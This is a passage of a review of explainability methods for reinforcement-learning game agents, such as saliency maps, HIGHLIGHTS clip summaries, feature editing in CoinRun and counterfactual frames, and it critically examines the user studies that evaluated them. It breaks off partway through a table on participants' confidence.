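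Puri and colleagues measured how well SARFA works on chess. For Atari, they show example frames, in which SARFA's maps look more focused than those of Greydanus and colleagues. For chess, they asked three experts to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched these marks better than those from earlier methods did. Chess players also solved more puzzles with SARFA's maps than without any. But the experts marked the pieces that justify the move to a human player, and the chess program may have arrived at the same move by a different calculation.

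*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) also makes maps specific to an action. Its program, VisionMask, learns to generate these maps and beat five baselines on a measure of faithfulness in six environments. A more faithful map is a better starting point for explaining the agent's strategy, but someone still has to infer the strategy from it.

### From a map to a story about the agent

Greydanus and colleagues used their maps to describe several strategies. Their Pong agent won over 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the built-in opponent could not return. The researchers had thought, from watching it play, that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But in the maps, little besides the agent's own paddle was salient as the ball approached. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the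 game is deterministic.

In Breakout, the saliency for the reward estimate at one point settled on the far left of the brick wall and stayed there for 70 frames. The researchers interpreted this as a "tunneling mode", in which the agent digs through the wall so that the ball can bounce along the top and knock out many bricks.

If the Pong explanation is right, the kill shot should fail when the opponent moves slightly differently. Greydanus and colleagues reported no such test. They did test the mapping method itself on agents whose main cue they already knew. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded the move an expert agent would most probably make, and trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents got random hints. The two groups looked alike in play, but their saliency maps clearly differed, and the hints were salient for the agents that could use them.

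Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that this is the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified a map, and that they did so with a feature they had inserted themselves. The case is good evidence that the method can find a strong cue in one place, but much weaker evidence for the Pong explanation, which concerns a sequence of moves and why it works. Maier and colleagues have built a copy of the Atari console that reproduces 64 games exactly and supplies gradients, so researchers can try explanation methods on a mechanism they fully understand. Their own demonstration covers the path from the joystick to the screen, so it tests explanations of the console rather than of an agent's network.

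The maps also helped find faults. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to be tracking the corridors they had cleared, while the ghosts were not salient. Greydanus and colleagues suspected that the cause was the lack of any penalty for being caught, which may also explain the risky moves in DRL-Monitor's snapshots. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training another agent with such a penalty.

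They also tried the method on the agents' memory, shrinking the stored numbers by 1% and measuring how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, memory mattered most just before the ball reached the paddle. They acknowledge that the policy may simply be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

### Moving the tunnel, the score and the enemies

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 papers, that relied on saliency maps as evidence. Forty of these claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further evidence. That evidence came from additional runs of the game in one case and from altered frames in the other two. For example, researchers who suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route added a pellet next to the route, and the agent went past without eating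 it.

Some claims were almost impossible to test. One stated that an agent in a submarine game had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would count against that. Atrey and colleagues therefore proposed a standard form for claims, in which researchers state what is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour results.

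Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims by changing the game's underlying state. Blurring a patch changes only the pixels and can produce frames that the game would never draw, so the network's response to them may mean little. The researchers instead used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher set the position of every object before the game draws the frame. They reasoned that, because the trained network is fixed, a map that reflects what the agent has learned about an object should give that object similar saliency wherever it appears. They tested this with three kinds of map, based on blurring, masking whole objects, and gradients.

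The Breakout claim was that the agent recognises a partly finished tunnel and aims the ball at it. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, which moved the tunnel without changing its shape. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. To check whether the paddle's position on the right explained this, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original saliency pattern still did not return. They concluded that the saliency depended too heavily on location to support a general claim about aiming at tunnels.

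As in the corridor problem, "aim at the tunnel" and "aim at this part of the wall" fit the original frames equally well, but they call for different shots once the tunnel moves. Atrey and colleagues measured only saliency in the altered frames, not how often the agent sent the ball into the moved tunnel. Their test therefore undermines the saliency map as evidence that the agent aims at the tunnel, but it doesn't show whether the agent does.

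The other tests used Amidar, in which the player tries to cover a grid of tracks while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep its place on a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways: resetting it to 0 every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. They ran each version 50 times and tracked the first 1,000 steps.

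The changes reduced the agent's reward to different degrees, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score varied over time almost as it did in the normal game. Across the three kinds of map, the reported correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from −0.10 to 0.29. The map therefore correctly showed that the score matters to this agent, but gave almost no indication of how. The agent may use the score as a guide to the route, or an impossible score may just disrupt the network. Either would lower the reward, so a fair test of whether the score guides the route would need to compare the paths the agent took.

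The remaining claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to spot and avoid nearby ones. Atrey and colleagues formed this impression from watching the maps. When they measured it over 1,000 frames with object masking, the correlation between distance and saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. When they moved the enemies, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.04. With blurring, closer enemies tended to be slightly more salient in ordinary play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. The strongest of these accounts for only about 10% of the variation. After they moved the enemies, the correlations with blurring were weak, some positive and some negative.

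All three predictions failed, and Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can help explore an agent but not explain it. They tested only two games and one training algorithm, so predictions from the maps might be more accurate for other agents. But the enemy test is a reason for caution about any conclusion drawn from watching maps, since people who knew the method well saw a pattern that was barely there.

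### Naming the features and then removing them

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) also started from saliency, but they looked inside the network and then edited it. Their agent plays the coin-collecting game CoinRun, which generates each level's layout at random. The agent has no memory and sees one 64 × 64 frame at a time, with its current speed shown in a corner. It is rewarded only for reaching the coin, so its value estimate is roughly the probability that it will complete the level.

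They concentrated on the third of the network's five convolutional layers and asked how much each activation there contributed to the value estimate. They used a method called integrated gradients. It scales the layer's activations up from zero to their actual levels and averages, along the way, how sensitive the value *V* is to each one:

contribution of *a* = *a* × (average of ∂V/∂a between zero and the actual activations)

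The contributions add up to the difference between the agent's value estimate and the estimate with the whole layer set to zero. If the two estimates are 0.90 and 0.80, a coin might contribute 0.15 and a buzzsaw −0.05. Unlike the squared changes in a blur map, these contributions show whether an object raises or lowers the estimate.

Hilton and colleagues grouped the layer's 32 channels with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the data by combining a small set of patterns. They worked out what each pattern responds to by looking at the patches of recorded frames that activated it most strongly. Many patterns had an obvious meaning, such as coins, buzzsaws, or enemies moving left. They could then colour the map by type of object, so that a viewer can see that a buzzsaw in a particular place is lowering the value, where an ordinary map would only mark the place.

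This made individual failures easier to understand. The agent failed about 1 level in 200. In one failure, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid it. Because the agent has no memory, it could not take into account an obstacle it had seen a moment earlier. The researchers also found errors in the value estimate, which rose from 95% to 98% when the network mistook a curved shape in the background for a coin, and fell from 94% to 85% when it mistook the crouching player for a buzzsaw. Each error lasted one step and did not affect the agent's behaviour. These cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such explanations work.

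The edits provide much stronger evidence. If a pattern really carries information about buzzsaws, an agent that can't use it should hit more buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. Each pattern is a direction *v* in the space of channels. Hilton and colleagues changed the weights of the next layer so that it ignored whatever part of the activations lay along *v*:

a → a − v(v · a) / (v · v)

Since most patterns consisted almost entirely of one channel, this was close to disconnecting that channel. They then ran each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded the cause of each failure. The table gives the percentage of levels failed due to each cause.

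| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Failures caused by buzzsaws rose more than thirtyfold in the agent blinded to them, while other failures hardly changed. The other edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, probably because enemies can turn around after the agent fails to notice them.

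Recording failures by type rules out general damage to the network as the cause, since that would have increased every type. The collisions also show that the features affect the agent's movements. The researchers had found the features through the value estimate, and an agent could in principle use a feature to estimate its chances without using it to choose its actions.

The edits only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed 32.20% of levels because of them, compared with 12.76% for the edited agent. Further editing achieved only about 50% blindness before it affected other abilities. The network must therefore have another way of detecting buzzsaws that the coloured map does not show.

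The edits also don't identify the agent's goal. Coins usually contributed positively to the value estimate, but these levels always end with both a coin and long walls. Hilton and colleagues give an example in which seeing the end of a level should raise the estimate by 2%. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both would give the same estimate but different maps. Other CoinRun agents ran past the coin when researchers moved it, so a positive contribution from the coin doesn't show that an agent is seeking it.

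### Varied levels and readable features

Hilton and colleagues found readable features only in agents trained on many different levels. An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each one lasted, and its features picked out irrelevant background objects. They proposed that readable features tend to arise if and only if the training situations are varied enough. In CoinRun, the arrangement of objects varies from level to level, and the readable layer is the one that locates objects.

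To test the idea, they trained two agents at each of seven training set sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels. Two researchers then judged how many of each agent's features made sense. Agents trained on 100 levels completed about 63% of unseen levels, and an average of 20% of their features made sense to the researchers. These figures rose to 97% and 68% with 10,000 training levels, and to 99% and 84% with 100,000.

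The trend is strong, but the ratings were noisy. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features readable and the other 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues report that the raters could partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and that they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven". The agents with more readable features were also much better at unseen levels, so the experiment can't separate the effect of level variety from the effect of learning the game properly.

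The kind of variety also matters. The program puts the coin at the end of every level, so generating more levels can make the coin detector easier to find without making the agent more likely to follow the coin.

### Following saliency through training

A saliency map of a fully trained agent doesn't show when during training the agent came to depend on an object. Greydanus and colleagues had compared maps from several stages of training by eye. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) measured the changes by adding up the saliency on each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and tracking its share of the total. They used the same 50 frames throughout, so any change came from the network.

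Beylier and colleagues compared Breakout agents trained with four algorithms. With all four, saliency moved from the bricks to the ball and paddle before scores improved. Eventually, the bricks had about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-values, but only about 20% in those trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward, while the others played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the upper wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

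Here the maps did anticipate behaviour, across ten agents per algorithm. The test shows that behaviour depends on how the bricks look, but it doesn't show what the agents do with them. It may also help explain the tunnel result, because the agent that Atrey and colleagues tested was trained with A2C. An agent trained with DQN might have responded differently to a moved tunnel, though nobody in these studies tried it.

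Beylier and colleagues also built versions of Pong with two balls and different rewards. In 100 trials per agent, agents that could reach only one ball mostly went for the one that had been more salient, even when the balls' colours were swapped. Agents trained with a second ball that earned nothing still sometimes went for it, and it also kept some saliency in their maps.

These games look much the same every time, whereas layouts vary in CoinRun, the game used in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025). Pandev trained five kinds of agent for a million steps on 10 levels and made saliency maps at five points during training. Some agents received an extra reward for reaching states they could not predict well. According to Pandev, the saliency of one such agent gradually settled on platform edges and collectible objects, while a DQN agent's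 maps remained diffuse.

Pandev read these maps by eye and did not test the readings by changing the levels or the networks. The measurements don't confirm the readings either, since salient areas covered 37.6% of the frame for the agent with the supposedly focused maps and 28.1% for the DQN agent with the supposedly diffuse ones. Ten levels is also very few, given that Hilton and colleagues found hardly any readable features in agents trained on 100. A direct test would hide the platform edges from each saved version of the agent and count its falls. If the readings are right, versions with more salient edges should fall more often.

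## Selected moments from Pac-Man agents, shown to people

A saliency map covers a single frame, so someone still has to choose which frames to explain. DRL-Monitor kept too many frames of Ms. Pac-Man for most people to look through. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) described a program that reduces an agent's games to five short clips, and judged it by whether the clips helped people assess the agent.

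### Ranking moments by what is at stake

HIGHLIGHTS gives every state an importance score:

importance = highest Q-value − lowest Q-value

A large gap means the agent estimates that it would lose a lot of reward by making the wrong move. The program scores each state as the agent plays 50 games. Once the summary has five clips, a new state is added only if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring state in the summary, whose clip it replaces. Each clip lasts 40 states, ten of which come after the important one, so that viewers can see how the agent got there and what happened next.

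The highest-scoring states are often near-duplicates, such as a series of narrow escapes. The diversity version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, therefore compares each new state only with the most similar one in the summary, and replaces that one if the new state scores higher. This lets a less important but different moment stay in the summary.

Suppose Pac-Man can move in four directions and the summary has room for two clips. A power pill is a large pellet that lets Pac-Man eat ghosts for a short time. The agent meets these states in order:

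| State | Up | Down | Left | Right | Importance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: ghost close by on the right | 45 | 40 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| B: power pill just above, ghosts approaching | 70 | 38 | 40 | 35 | 35 |
| C: ghost close by on the right again | 44 | 39 | 48 | 6 | 42 |
| D: empty area, power pill 20 steps away | 41.3 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 41.3 | 0.8 |

A and B fill the summary's two places. When C arrives, HIGHLIGHTS compares its score of 42 with the lowest in the summary, B's 35, and replaces B with C. The viewer sees two almost identical escapes. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares C with A instead and leaves C out, so the viewer sees one escape and one power pill. Both versions leave out D.

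### What the rule misses

With the pill worth 50 points and a discount factor of 0.99, a step towards it in state D has a Q-value of about 41.3 and a step away about 40.5, so all four actions are almost equally good. But an agent that crosses the empty area straight to the pill reveals its goal. An escape from a ghost reveals much less, because almost any competent agent would escape. The extra frames help a little, since a clip centred on eating the pill also shows the 29 states before it.

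*I Don't Think So* (2021) notes that different agents tend to share the same important states, such as reaching a goal or avoiding danger. If they act alike in those states, their summaries may look alike even when one agent is much better overall. Viewers can also misread a well-chosen clip. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which presents a similar way of making clips, reports that people sometimes could not tell which part of the behaviour a clip was meant to show.

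The rule also depends on the agent's Q-values being accurate. An agent that has not learned to avoid ghosts might value all four moves in state A at about 50. The gap would be close to 0, so the program would skip the moment that shows the agent's weakness. Amir and Amir acknowledge that poor agents may fail to identify states that people would consider important.

### Choosing the better player

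Amir and Amir tested the clips on three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, with average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. The agents used seven hand-made features of the game as input instead of images. Participants watched clips of two agents, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a small bonus for choosing the better one.

In the first experiment, with 40 participants, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips were particularly misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early on. In the second experiment, with 48 participants, the diversity version improved choices between the two weakest agents, the hardest pair to tell apart, but made no significant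 difference for the other pairs.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When comparing the 400-game and 2,000-game agents in the first experiment, participants chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary don't know what it has left out.

### Three agents with different rewards

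Being able to pick the better player doesn't require knowing what either player is trying to do. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, asked about both, using agents that play the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man from the screen. They trained three DQN agents for 5 million steps each:

- The regular agent's reward was the increase in the game score.
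- The power pill agent earned reward only for eating power pills.
- The fear-ghosts agent had the regular reward plus a penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it.

The Atari game has nine joystick actions, and some, such as "left" and "up-left", do the same thing in many states. Two of the three agents had largely neglected certain actions, so their Q-values could be arbitrarily low. Huber and colleagues therefore measured importance as the gap between the highest and second-highest Q-values. In the four-state example, this makes B the most important state, with a gap of 30, while A's gap falls from 45 to 5.

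The new measure has the opposite weakness. If "left" and "up-left" both lead to safety and every other action leads into a ghost, the top two Q-values may be almost equal. The measure then rates the state as unimportant, although most actions would be fatal.

Huber and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of play per agent, ranked the states, and skipped any that looked too much like one already chosen. Each summary had five clips of about three seconds, each showing a chosen state with the ten states before and after it.

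They recruited 133 people and divided them into four groups. Two groups saw randomly chosen moments and two saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. In each pair, one group also saw saliency maps as a green overlay, made by tracing the chosen action's Q-value back through the network to the pixels.

Participants first studied each agent separately. They described its strategy in their own words and chose up to three objects they thought mattered most to it from a list of six: Pac-Man, power pills, normal pills, ghosts, blue (edible) ghosts and cherries. Correct objects earned a point, and wrong ones lost half a point or a whole point. Participants then compared the agents in pairs and chose the one they would want to play for them. The analysis left out five people from the first task and eleven from the second because they had not watched enough of the videos.

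| What participants saw | Object score, all three agents | Correct choices of the better agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random moments with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Selected moments | 2.50 | 70% |
| Selected moments with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Selecting the moments raised the object score significantly, both without maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if selection had no effect. Selection also improved the choice of agent among people who saw no maps (p = 0.014), but the difference between the two groups with maps was not significant (p = 0.18).

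The saliency maps did not significantly improve any measure, though two results came fairly close to significance. With random moments, the maps raised correct choices from 54% to 65% (p = 0.062). With selected moments, they raised the score for written descriptions from 1.50 to 2.13 (p = 0.088), mainly because more people noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man.

With random moments, the maps may have done harm, since the object score fell by half. The one-sided test for an improvement gave a p-value of 0.965, so a test for a decline would have given about 0.035. That comparison was unplanned and needs to be repeated, but people plausibly misread the maps. In pilot studies, saliency was widely scattered when the agent had not yet learned what was important, but some participants took this as a sign of a good agent that considered a lot of information.

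Most participants didn't mention the maps when they explained their answers. Huber and colleagues also found that the maps did not depend on the specific action, so they could not show a viewer why the agent went left instead of right. SARFA, the action-specific method tested on chess, was designed to address this problem, and a study using such maps might get different results.

### Who decides which strategy is correct

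Two of the researchers who had trained the agents wrote the answer key before the study. For the power pill agent, for example, the correct objects were power pills and Pac-Man. The key is based largely on the rewards, so the object score measures how well people identified the goals that the researchers had tried to give the agents.

The agents may have learned a different strategy from the one their rewards were meant to teach, as the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin did. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth for the agents' reasoning. They also note that the saliency maps did not help people tell the agents' goals apart, which they take as a sign that the agents were not attending directly to the objects they were rewarded for. An intervention would give a stronger answer key, for example moving the power pills and recording whether the power pill agent changed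 its route. Without such a test, a participant who correctly described an unintended strategy could lose points.

### Frames in which the agent would act differently

Instead of marking the important parts of a frame, an explanation can show a counterfactual, which is a version of the frame changed so that the agent acts differently. Suppose the agent avoids the shortest route to a pill while a ghost is nearby. It may be avoiding the ghost, or it may have failed to find the route. If it would take that route in the same frame without the ghost, it is more likely to be avoiding the ghost.

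Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, trained a network, the generator, to make these frames. It receives a game frame and a target action, and its training combines three requirements:

1. A second network should be unable to tell the altered frame from a real one.
2. The second network also learns to predict the agent's action from a frame, and for the altered frame it should predict the target action.
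3. If the generator then changes the altered frame back to suit the original action, the result should match the original frame. This discourages unnecessary changes.

The second requirement uses an imitation of the agent, so a frame can satisfy it without changing what the agent itself would do. When the researchers gave the altered frames to the three Pac-Man agents, the agents chose the target action in only 59%, 49% and 46% of cases. These rates are well above the 20% to 28% for an earlier method, but the label on an altered frame is still wrong about half the time. Part of the failure may come from the test, which gave the agents four copies of one altered frame, whereas they normally receive four successive frames, which show movement.

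After exclusions, the user study had 81 participants in three groups. Everyone saw five HIGHLIGHTS-DIV states per agent as still images, each with the agent's action. One group saw only these images, another also saw counterfactuals from the earlier method, and the third also saw counterfactuals from GANterfactual-RL. For each agent, participants selected up to two important objects. They earned a point if they selected the object tied to the agent's reward and no other object except Pac-Man, which didn't affect the score.

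The average score out of 3 was 0.80 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the earlier method and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL. GANterfactual-RL did significantly better than both alternatives (p = 0.001 and p = 0.038). Its benefit was larger than that of the saliency maps, even though many of the altered frames were probably inaccurate.

The exclusions may have inflated the result for GANterfactual-RL, though. The researchers removed people who had not looked at any of the counterfactuals, which could only affect the groups that were given them. All 30 people in the group without counterfactuals stayed in the analysis, but only 23 of the 30 in the GANterfactual-RL group did. If the people who ignored the counterfactuals were also less careful in general, removing them favoured the new method. An analysis that kept everyone would show how much this matters.

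Participants also had to choose which agent should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. Neither kind of counterfactual improved these choices significantly. To choose well, people need to know which strategies work in the game as well as what each agent's goal is. One agent received a small reward for every step it stayed alive. It survived for about 6,490 steps on average but scored only 944 points, while the agent trained on the ordinary score survived for about 708 steps and scored 2,036 points. Someone who correctly saw that the first agent avoided ghosts might still have expected it to score more.

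### Why 50% and 37% are hard to compare

In the 2023 study, Huber and colleagues report that people who saw their counterfactuals scored 50% of the maximum for understanding the agents, compared with 37% for people who saw saliency maps in the 2021 study. The 50% should be 55%, since the score was 1.65 out of 3. The two percentages come from different tests, so they don't show that counterfactuals explain strategy better than saliency maps.

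The 2021 study used video clips, allowed three objects per agent and deducted points for mistakes. The 2023 study used still images, allowed two objects and gave either one point or none. The agents also differed. Rewarding an agent for every step it survives may produce a more recognisable strategy than adding a penalty to the normal score, which would make the question easier. The participants came from separate groups, so they may not have been equally able or careful.

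The 2021 and 2023 scales don't match, as the scores of the groups without extra explanations show. In 2021, people who saw selected clips without maps scored 2.50, almost the same as the 2.55 with maps, so their percentage would also have been about 36% or 37%. In 2023, people who saw selected images without counterfactuals scored only 27%. Comparisons within each study are safer. Counterfactuals doubled the score of the relevant control group, while saliency maps left it almost unchanged. To establish which explanation is better, researchers would have to randomly assign people to one or the other, with the same agents, moments and questions.

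### Predicting the agent's next action

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) made a similar direct comparison in *RACCER*, but between two types of counterfactual. They argue that a small change to an image can produce a situation the agent could hardly ever reach. RACCER instead searches through possible sequences of moves for a state where the agent would take the other action. It favours short sequences that the agent would be likely to choose and that usually lead to that state despite random events.

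The test used a 5 × 5 grid in which the agent has to shoot a dragon, with trees and walls in the way. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV again selected the states, but Gajcin and Dusparic had to modify it because it originally selected mostly states in which the agent should shoot. The gap rule is biased towards a single kind of decision, and the diversity check had not removed that bias.

For each of two agents, participants saw ten states with counterfactuals and then predicted the agent's action in ten others without help. The 63 people who had seen RACCER's counterfactuals were right 76.19% of the time, compared with 70.94% for the 58 who had seen GANterfactual-RL's (p = 0.0185), a difference of about one correct answer in 20.

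Predicting actions in states without an explanation is a better check than picking objects, since the predictions can be compared with what the agent does. But the new states came from the same selection as the training ones, so the test covered only familiar conditions. The study also had no group without counterfactuals, so it can't show how much either method helped. GANterfactual-RL was at a disadvantage too, because it was designed for images and this grid was a set of discrete features.

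As in the Pac-Man study, understanding the agents did not translate into choosing the right one. One agent preferred cheap routes and the other quick ones. When asked which agent they would use to save cost or time, people chose correctly 53.17% of the time with RACCER and 58.62% with GANterfactual-RL, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

### Replacing the clips with a written summary

More recently, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) questioned whether people should have to work out an agent's strategy from clips. In *SySLLM*, they had a language model write a summary of an agent from descriptions of what it saw and did in 50 episodes. The agents moved through small grid rooms, and those in the user study had to find a key and unlock a door.

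Of 192 participants, 75.5% thought the written summary was better than HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. However, when participants matched a summary to a video of the right agent, the two formats did not differ significantly on any of the three questions. Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted. The language model wrote the summary from records of behaviour, so the reasons it gave were guesses about the agent's network, much like those a person might make after watching the clips.

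One summary stated that an agent with a narrow field of view followed the wall on its right. Admoni and colleagues checked the summaries against the opinions of six graduate students who had watched videos of the agents, and found agreement on about 80% of the points. If another rule produced the same paths in those rooms, the students and the language model could both have mistaken it for wall-following. Putting the agent in a room where following the right-hand wall leads away from the key would test this more directly.

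## Naming a Ms. Pac-Man agent's goal from one explained frame

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (October 2025), Mark Towers and three colleagues asked how much people can infer from a single moment of play. Participants saw one frame of Ms. Pac-Man with an explanation of what the agent was doing there, and picked the agent's goal from a list of four. Towers's doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (2025), describes the same experiment more fully.

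### Four rewards and twenty frames

Towers and colleagues trained four DQN agents for 10 million steps each. Every agent had a different reward:

- **Eat dots:** 1 for each dot.
- **Eat power pills and ghosts:** 1 for each power pill or blue (edible) ghost eaten.
- **Survive:** 0.5 for every step alive.
- **Lose a life:** −0.5 for every step alive, so the agent does best by getting caught quickly.

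The goals included one that no human player would have, because people who debug agents need to recognise strange behaviour as well as sensible behaviour.

The researchers took 20 frames, five from each agent's play, and explained every frame for all four agents. Each frame appeared equally often with each correct answer, so anyone who looked only at the frame would be right 25% of the time on average. The researchers recruited 100 people online, and each person answered four questions with each of four types of explanation, for a total of 400 answers per type.

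Gyevnar and Towers (2025) had proposed this kind of test in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. It treats the reward each agent trained on as the correct answer, but as in the earlier Pac-Man studies, an agent could have learned a different goal. These four rewards call for such different behaviour that they probably match the agents' goals in ordinary play, though the researchers didn't move the pills or ghosts to check.

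### What people saw

For one explanation, a program searched a record of the agent's past play for a moment similar to the frame and showed a video of what the agent did next.

Another explanation was a forecast of the agent's rewards, using a method from Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*. A Q-value adds up all future rewards, so it hides when they will arrive. With a discount factor of 0.95, a single reward of 4 on the fifth step is worth 4 × 0.95⁴, or 3.26. Rewards of 1 on each of the second to fifth steps are worth 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴, or 3.52. The two totals are close, although one agent has to wait for a single large reward and the other collects small ones along the way. The method splits the Q-value into separate expected values (E):

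Q = E[r₁] + γE[r₂] + … + γ³⁹E[r₄₀] + E[all later rewards, discounted]

The expected total reward can be split into parts because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values. The total doesn't determine its parts, though, so the network needs one output for each part and extra training to learn them. Participants saw a bar chart of the expected rewards for the next 40 steps, with a description written by a language model.

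The other two explanations covered only the next action. One was a sentence that named the action, such as "move up", and the other was a SARFA saliency map for it.

The table gives the overall accuracy and the number of correct answers for each goal, out of about 100.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Eat dots | Pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Video of similar play | 53.0% | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 |
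| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 |

If people guessed all 400 answers, their accuracy would fall between about 21% and 29% in 95% of such experiments. Accuracy with the sentence and with the saliency map was within that range. With the video, 44 people identified at least three of the four goals. Between five and nine did so with each of the other explanations, and about five would do so by guessing.

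The sentence's low score also shows how much the choice of test matters. Anyone who had read the sentence would have scored perfectly on the usual test, predicting the agent's next action, but the sentence hardly helped readers name the agent's goal.

### What gave the goals away

The reward charts helped mainly with "lose a life", the only goal with negative rewards. People could identify it from bars that pointed down, without understanding the rest of the chart. They could also rule it out when the bars pointed up, and chose it in only 24 of 299 answers about the other agents. In the remaining 275 answers, people picked the right goal from the other three options 89 times, or 32%, which is close to the 33% expected from guessing.

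The charts probably contained enough information for participants to do better. The surviving agent earns a reward on every step, so a chart of 40 steps should show a continuous row of bars. The dot eater earns one every two or three steps, which should produce regular peaks, and the pill and ghost eater earns one every 20 to 30 steps, which should produce one or two isolated peaks. But 42 people took the surviving agent for the dot eater, and only 27 named it correctly. Towers suggests that participants lacked the technical knowledge to connect the timing of rewards with a goal, and several said they couldn't read the charts.

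The video errors mostly involved goals that lead to similar behaviour. More people mistook the dot eater for the pill and ghost eater (46) than named it correctly (41). For the agent trying to lose a life, 28 people answered "pills and ghosts" and 21 answered "survive". Such an agent approaches ghosts, as a ghost hunter does. But it has to avoid blue ghosts, because it would eat them instead of losing a life, so it can briefly look like an agent that wants to survive. One participant couldn't tell whether an agent intended to be eaten or was just bad at avoiding ghosts.

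When given the sentence, people were best at identifying the goal "survive", but they also gave that answer in about a third of the questions about other agents. Towers suggests that they preferred to believe an agent was trying to stay alive. The sentence also gave them little information, since different agents chose the same action in nine of the 20 frames. As in the corridor, even a perfect reader couldn't have used the action alone to tell those agents apart.

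### Whether the saliency maps misled people

When people saw saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four agents. They most often identified the surviving agent as the pill and ghost eater, and vice versa. They most often identified the dot eater as the pill and ghost eater, and the agent trying to lose a life as the dot eater.

Towers and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between people and networks. To infer a goal from a map, viewers have to assume that the network relies on the same objects as a person with that goal would. If it relies on others, viewers will keep inferring a different goal. Even when the objects match, a bright ghost could mean that the agent is fleeing from it, hunting it or trying to be caught by it. One participant was unsure whether the highlighted areas were places to escape to or things the agent wanted.

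These are good reasons to expect mistakes, but the evidence for consistent mistakes is weak. The leading wrong answer beat the right one by only 30 to 27 for the dot eater and 33 to 27 for the surviving agent. If everyone had guessed, a wrong answer would have come first for all four agents about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). A chi-squared test of whether people's answers varied with the agent gives a p-value of about 0.2.

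The largest gap was for "lose a life", where 37 people answered "eat dots" and 16 answered correctly. But people who saw saliency maps rarely chose "lose a life" for any agent, so the results fit the simpler explanation that people learned almost nothing about the goal from the maps and chose the answers they found most plausible.

### Confidence and accuracy

After each question, participants rated their confidence in their answer on a five-point scale. In the table, "confident" means either of the top two ratings. After finishing with each type of explanation, participants also rated how well it had helped them understand the agent's goal.

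| Explanation | Accuracy, all answers | Confident answers, out of 400 | Accuracy, confident answers | Understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Video of similar play | 53.0% | 271 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 180 | 37% | 3.01 |
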